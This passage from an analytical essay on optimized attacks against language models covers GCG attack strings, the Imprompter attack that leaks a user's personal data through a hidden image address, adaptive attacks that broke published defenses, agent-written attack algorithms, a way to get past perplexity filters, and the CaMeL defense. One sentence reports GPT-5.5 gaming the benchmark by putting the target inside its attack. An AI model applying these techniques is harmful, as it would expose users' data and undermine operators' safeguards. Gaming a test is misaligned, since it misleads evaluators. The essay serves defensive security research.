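The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad part would write. Suppose *α* is about two in a billion, so that ln 1/*α* is 20, and *β* is 10. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the bad part by about 22,000. Two sentences make the odds roughly even, and a third raises them to about 22,000 to one. With *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, which rounds up to three sentences. These values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for LLaMA models, using models tuned to behave badly as stand-ins for the bad part.

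They also found signs that safety training lowers *α* but raises *β*, which would make bad behavior rarer without an attack but easier to bring out with one. They leave this as a conjecture.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. A program that ignores its prompt and swears in one sentence out of a thousand has a non-zero probability of swearing, but no prompt can make it swear more often. The theorem does not apply to this program because it has no component that always swears and that a prompt could favor. It applies to a real model only to the extent that the model resembles a mixture with such a component.

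Geiping's group repeated the numbers test with targets and attacks of different lengths. Longer numbers generally needed longer attacks, and the attack may have to grow faster than the target. If so, the maximum prompt length would limit how much text an attacker can make the model produce. But the results were noisy, and a better search algorithm might change them.

The group presents this as support for the theorem, but the connection is weak because the theorem limits the number of sentences needed to bring out a behavior and has no term for the length of a target. Counting alone already predicts some relationship between target length and attack length. One attack string can reliably force only one reply, and the 25,420 ASCII tokens form about 1.6 × 10¹³ strings of three tokens. There are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of 15 digits, so some of them need at least four tokens. The attack used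 256, which suggests that the search was far from efficient.

A simpler objection to the numbers test is that many chatbots would repeat a number if a user asked them to, and that request would also have to grow with the number. The search may sometimes find a disguised version of such a request. Several refund strings contain misspelled pieces of the target, including words about a complete refund and bank details. A refund string made only of punctuation, which can't contain such words, scored far lower. But the Chinese strings that produced a web address contained no part of the address.

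A target the operator has forbidden is therefore a stronger test of coercion than a harmless number. The refund attack is the best example, since its target contradicted the system prompt. Extraction is less clear, because Zheng's group found that a plain request was often enough.

### Where the attacks failed

Some attacks failed because their goal was badly chosen. When Geiping and colleagues searched for strings that made a list of standard refusals unlikely, LLaMA-2 often still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English. It called a user who wanted to spy through a neighbor's webcam "a scurvy knave". The loss was low because none of the listed refusals appeared, even though the attack had failed.

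GCG also failed when limited to very small token sets. The paper's examples are invisible characters, stacked marks, and a task from a 2023 prompt-hacking competition that required getting a specific reply with a prompt made only of emoji. Successful attacks may still exist that GCG could not find, because even 48 tokens form more than 10¹⁵ strings of ten tokens.

The group also tried to crash the computation. Many systems store a model's internal values in a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers above about 65,000. An attack that pushed a value past that limit could spoil the replies to every user whose request was in the same batch. The search never raised the values that high.

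Another experiment looked for strings that a model would treat as a particular word or name. Such strings could get around a ban on that word. In one example, LLaMA-2-13b-chat told a joke about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, although the prompt did not contain his name. But the strings were fairly hard to find, and attacks aimed directly at a behavior worked at least as well.

Even a successful attack did not always control the whole reply. After producing the obscenity, some models asked why the user had said it or objected to the language. Sometimes this seemed to result from role hacking, with the model attributing the words to the user. In other cases the model seemed to contradict its own output. The paper's success rate does not account for these recoveries. An objection after an insult may repair a conversation, but it comes too late if other software has already acted on the forced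 text.

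## What the attacks mean for robustness

Geiping and colleagues conclude from their experiments that operators should assume anything a language model generates from user input is insecure, and that there might be no way to fix this. They add that autonomous AI agents may therefore be further off than people believe.

As a precaution, LLM output should be treated as insecure, and a few successful attacks are enough to justify this. The experiments did not test the much stronger claim that there might be no fix, and the theorem by Wolf and colleagues supports that claim only under strong assumptions. Geiping's group set defenses aside because they thought it wiser to learn what attacks are possible before building defenses around narrow features of current attacks.

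The experiments by Geiping and colleagues also covered only open models whose weights they had. Those results matter because many companies run open models, and an attacker can download the same weights. Geiping's group inferred that closed commercial models could be attacked too, because Zou's group had reported that such attacks transfer. This made the step from open to closed models look small, although Geiping's group acknowledged that finding a string that transfers takes far more computing.

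### From open models to commercial products

Eight months later, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) took that step with two commercial chatbots in *Imprompter*. In their main example, a job applicant finds a prompt advertised on an online marketplace as a way to improve cover letters. The prompt is an unreadable mixture of writing systems and code fragments. She pastes it and her letter into LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, and gets what looks like an empty reply.

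The model picks out the user's name, contact details and other personal information and writes them into a web address on the attacker's server. The reply presents that address as the location of an image, which is a single transparent pixel. When the user's browser requests the image to display it, the request delivers the information to the attacker.

The string came from a gradient-based search similar to GCG, run over collections of conversations. It had to make the model produce a working command whatever the conversation contained, without giving a human reader any clue to its purpose. This is harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the command fails if even a bracket is missing. An ordinary jailbreak often needs to force only an opening such as "Sure", and the model continues from there.

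The string triggered the command every time on LeChat. The success rate of nearly 80% that Fu and colleagues report is a precision, the share of leaked items that were correct. An attack that leaked a correct name but missed the address and telephone number would have perfect precision. Similar strings worked on ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, and produced a correct command at least 80% of the time in local tests on three text models.

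Optimized attacks can work on commercial products, but these cases favored the attacker. Mistral and the developer of ChatGLM had both published weights for the models underlying their chatbots, and the researchers used those weights to compute their attack strings. The strings only had to work despite the differences between the published model and the product. Their success is much weaker evidence that such attacks would work against a company that has never released the weights of its model or a closely related one.

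Mistral fixed the leak by stopping LeChat from loading images from outside addresses. The model is no harder to coerce and could still write the address, but the browser would no longer request it.

### Defenses against attackers who adapt

A defense of the model itself would be more general, and researchers have proposed many. They have usually tested each defense against a fixed set of attack strings or a weak search not tailored to that defense. Such tests measure resistance to old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defense and change the attack until it works.

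In 2025, researchers used this adaptive approach to attack 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers tuned their methods to each defense, using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

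This is the best evidence for the pessimism of 2024, but it doesn't show that no fix exists, because the twelve failures involve only defenses invented so far. The attackers also spent considerable resources, so a defense they eventually broke may still deter someone with less time and money.

However, adapting an attack can take little effort. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested frontier models with jailbreaks based on fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play. It made roughly 50,000 attempts against each model, and at most about 100 (0.2%) worked. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from another method, in which an attacking model rewrote its prompt after each refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites.

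AI agents can now also improve the search algorithm. In *Claudini* (2026), which Geiping coauthored, researchers gave agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results. An agent wrote programs to search for attack strings rather than writing the strings itself. It proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it on a fixed computing budget, studied the result and repeated the process.

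The agents developed these algorithms on a task much like the numbers test. The target was 10 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, and the attack was a string of 15 tokens with no other context. Random targets are useful because an algorithm cannot succeed by exploiting the meaning of the text. On targets the agents had not seen, the best algorithm by Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average loss of 0.26. The strongest older method had a loss of 2.45, even after a conventional program tuned its settings.

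An attack could bypass the search by including the target, because the attack was longer than the target. GPT-5.5 found this shortcut within eight attempts and started its search from a string that included the target tokens. The researchers told it to stop and excluded that version from the main comparison. The same shortcut is possible in the original numbers test.

The more important test was on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in a part of its input marked as untrusted. The researchers took 50 ordinary requests and added an injection to the untrusted part of each, with 20 attack tokens meant to make the model answer "Hacked". The agents' best algorithms succeeded every time, while the best older algorithm, again after tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. On an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the best new algorithm succeeded 92% of the time.

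The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so the algorithms carried over to a new problem. The strings did not need to transfer from another model, because the researchers computed them with Meta-SecAlign's own weights. Forcing one word is also easier than forcing a working command. Even the older figure of 82% is bad, since existing methods reached it against a model trained specifically to resist injections.

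*Claudini* found little that was fundamentally new in the algorithms. The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings, and they depended on the library they were given. When Claude began with GCG alone, its best loss during development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The paper proposes that any new defense should at least survive this kind of automated attack. That seems a reasonable minimum, since a developer can now run one without hiring attack specialists.

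### Reasons for less pessimism

Most of these results assume that the attacker has the weights. The algorithms in *Claudini* need gradients from the model they attack, and the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish weights. An outsider must optimize on another model and hope that the string transfers, or use trial and error. The operator can make trial and error harder by limiting requests and blocking accounts that keep sending suspicious ones.

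Strings found by GCG are also easy to notice. An operator can run a small language model over each incoming message and measure the message's average surprise per token. GCG uses the same quantity as its loss, but here it is calculated for the prompt. A token with a probability of one in ten has a surprise of about 2.3, and one with a probability of one in 32,000 has a surprise of about 10.4. Ordinary sentences are mostly made of fairly predictable tokens, so a long run of improbable ones stands out.

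An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a string that satisfies both models by minimizing

*L* + *λS*,

where *L* is the usual loss, *S* is the average surprise of the attack tokens, and *λ* sets how much weight the search gives to looking normal. This leaves far fewer usable strings, and the search may fail. But an attack can also consist of plain language from the start, like the puzzles from Liu's group, and then it needs no such search to pass the filter. Filters have a cost for honest users as well, because program code, tables and mixtures of languages can look improbable too. Filtering is therefore a good answer to the particular strings in the 2024 paper and a poor one to attacks in general.

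The best argument for optimism is that newer models resist ordinary prompt injections much better. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacks aim to cause harm such as data theft or ransomware, and PromptArmor modeled them on attacks it had found in real use. The table shows some of the benchmark's results from late 2026, giving the share of attacks that succeeded against an earlier and a later model from each developer. The benchmark reports *k* = 5 attempts, which appears to mean five runs of each case.

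| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |

The margins of error are two to seven percentage points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. The improvements at xAI and OpenAI are much larger than these margins. The attack success rate for xAI's Grok dropped from 91.4% to 33.3% between two versions, and less than a quarter as many attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, which makes the low rates for the top models more persuasive.

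Developers also report progress. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI's October 2026 system card gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna 95.80% for resisting indirect injections, which are hidden in material the model reads. The company's models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests by July, when OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced an AI model trained to find new attacks. OpenAI used this attacker to train and test the GPT-6 models. A good score against an attacker used in training is encouraging, but an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

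Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. It also reports that the model is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it cannot verify. Injections often consist of such claims, so a benchmark may miss part of the problem.

How reassuring these percentages are depends on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports unusually detailed figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

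If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It took about 200, which suggests that some situations are easy to exploit and others resist almost indefinitely. The zero success rate in the coding environment fits this explanation, and it also shows how much the setting matters, since the model was the same. Operators who can choose what an agent reads and which tools it has may gain more by doing so than by waiting for the next model.

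### Limiting what an output can trigger

Another approach is to assume that the model's output may be insecure and limit what it can trigger. Mistral's fix for LeChat did this on a small scale, and so would a car dealer whose chatbot can promise a refund but cannot issue one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies the idea to a whole agent.

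Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the notes to forward the user's files to a stranger, the agent may follow it. CaMeL divides the work differently:

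1. A first model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
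4. Before an action with consequences, the software checks this record against a security policy. A policy might allow the document to go only to people who already have access to it. If the action breaks the policy, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The hidden instruction can still manipulate the second model, but that model can only fill in the values the program needs. It can't add a step that forwards other files. It could return the stranger's address in place of Bob's, and then the policy has to catch the error. The program and the policy provide the protection, and they work the same way however easily the models are manipulated, so having the weights and a better search algorithm doesn't help an attacker get past them.

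On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defense. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. This trade-off may suit a bank, but the lower completion rate and higher token use would both hurt a company that sells a cheap general assistant.

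Some tasks don't suit this design. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's latest email requests, the first model cannot write the program in advance, because the steps depend on text it must not see. Somebody also has to write the policies. Strict policies interrupt the user with requests for approval, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

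CaMeL also does not prevent much of what Geiping's group demonstrated. An injection in a message can still make a summary of it false, because summarizing involves no action that a policy could block. A string that makes the second model write without end would still waste computing time unless the operator limited its output. CaMeL also trusts the user's request. The job applicant in the *Imprompter* example pasted the attack in herself, so the first model would read it and might write the program the attacker wanted. A policy on where personal data may go could still prevent the leak, but only if someone had written one.

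### The forecast about agents

The forecast was wrong if it meant that companies would hold back agents until someone solved the security problem. Email assistants like the one Geiping and colleagues used as a warning in 2024 are now ordinary products. Anthropic sells a coding agent, and its September 2026 system card includes separate injection tests for coding, operating a computer and browsing the web, because customers use its models for all three. PromptArmor built its benchmark from office work that companies already give to agents.

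The forecast depended on people finding insecure agents unacceptable. Companies instead accepted the risk, as they do with fraud or with bugs in other software. They reduced it with better training, filters, restricted tools and requests for human approval, and the agents were useful enough to sell despite the risk that remained.

The forecast holds up better if it meant agents that can safely act alone on whatever they read. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models it first examined, and every leading model failed in some cases. Even at Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, an agent that handles thousands of messages a day gives attackers many chances. CaMeL offers firmer guarantees by taking decisions away from the model, but this makes the agent less autonomous than the ones the forecast was about.
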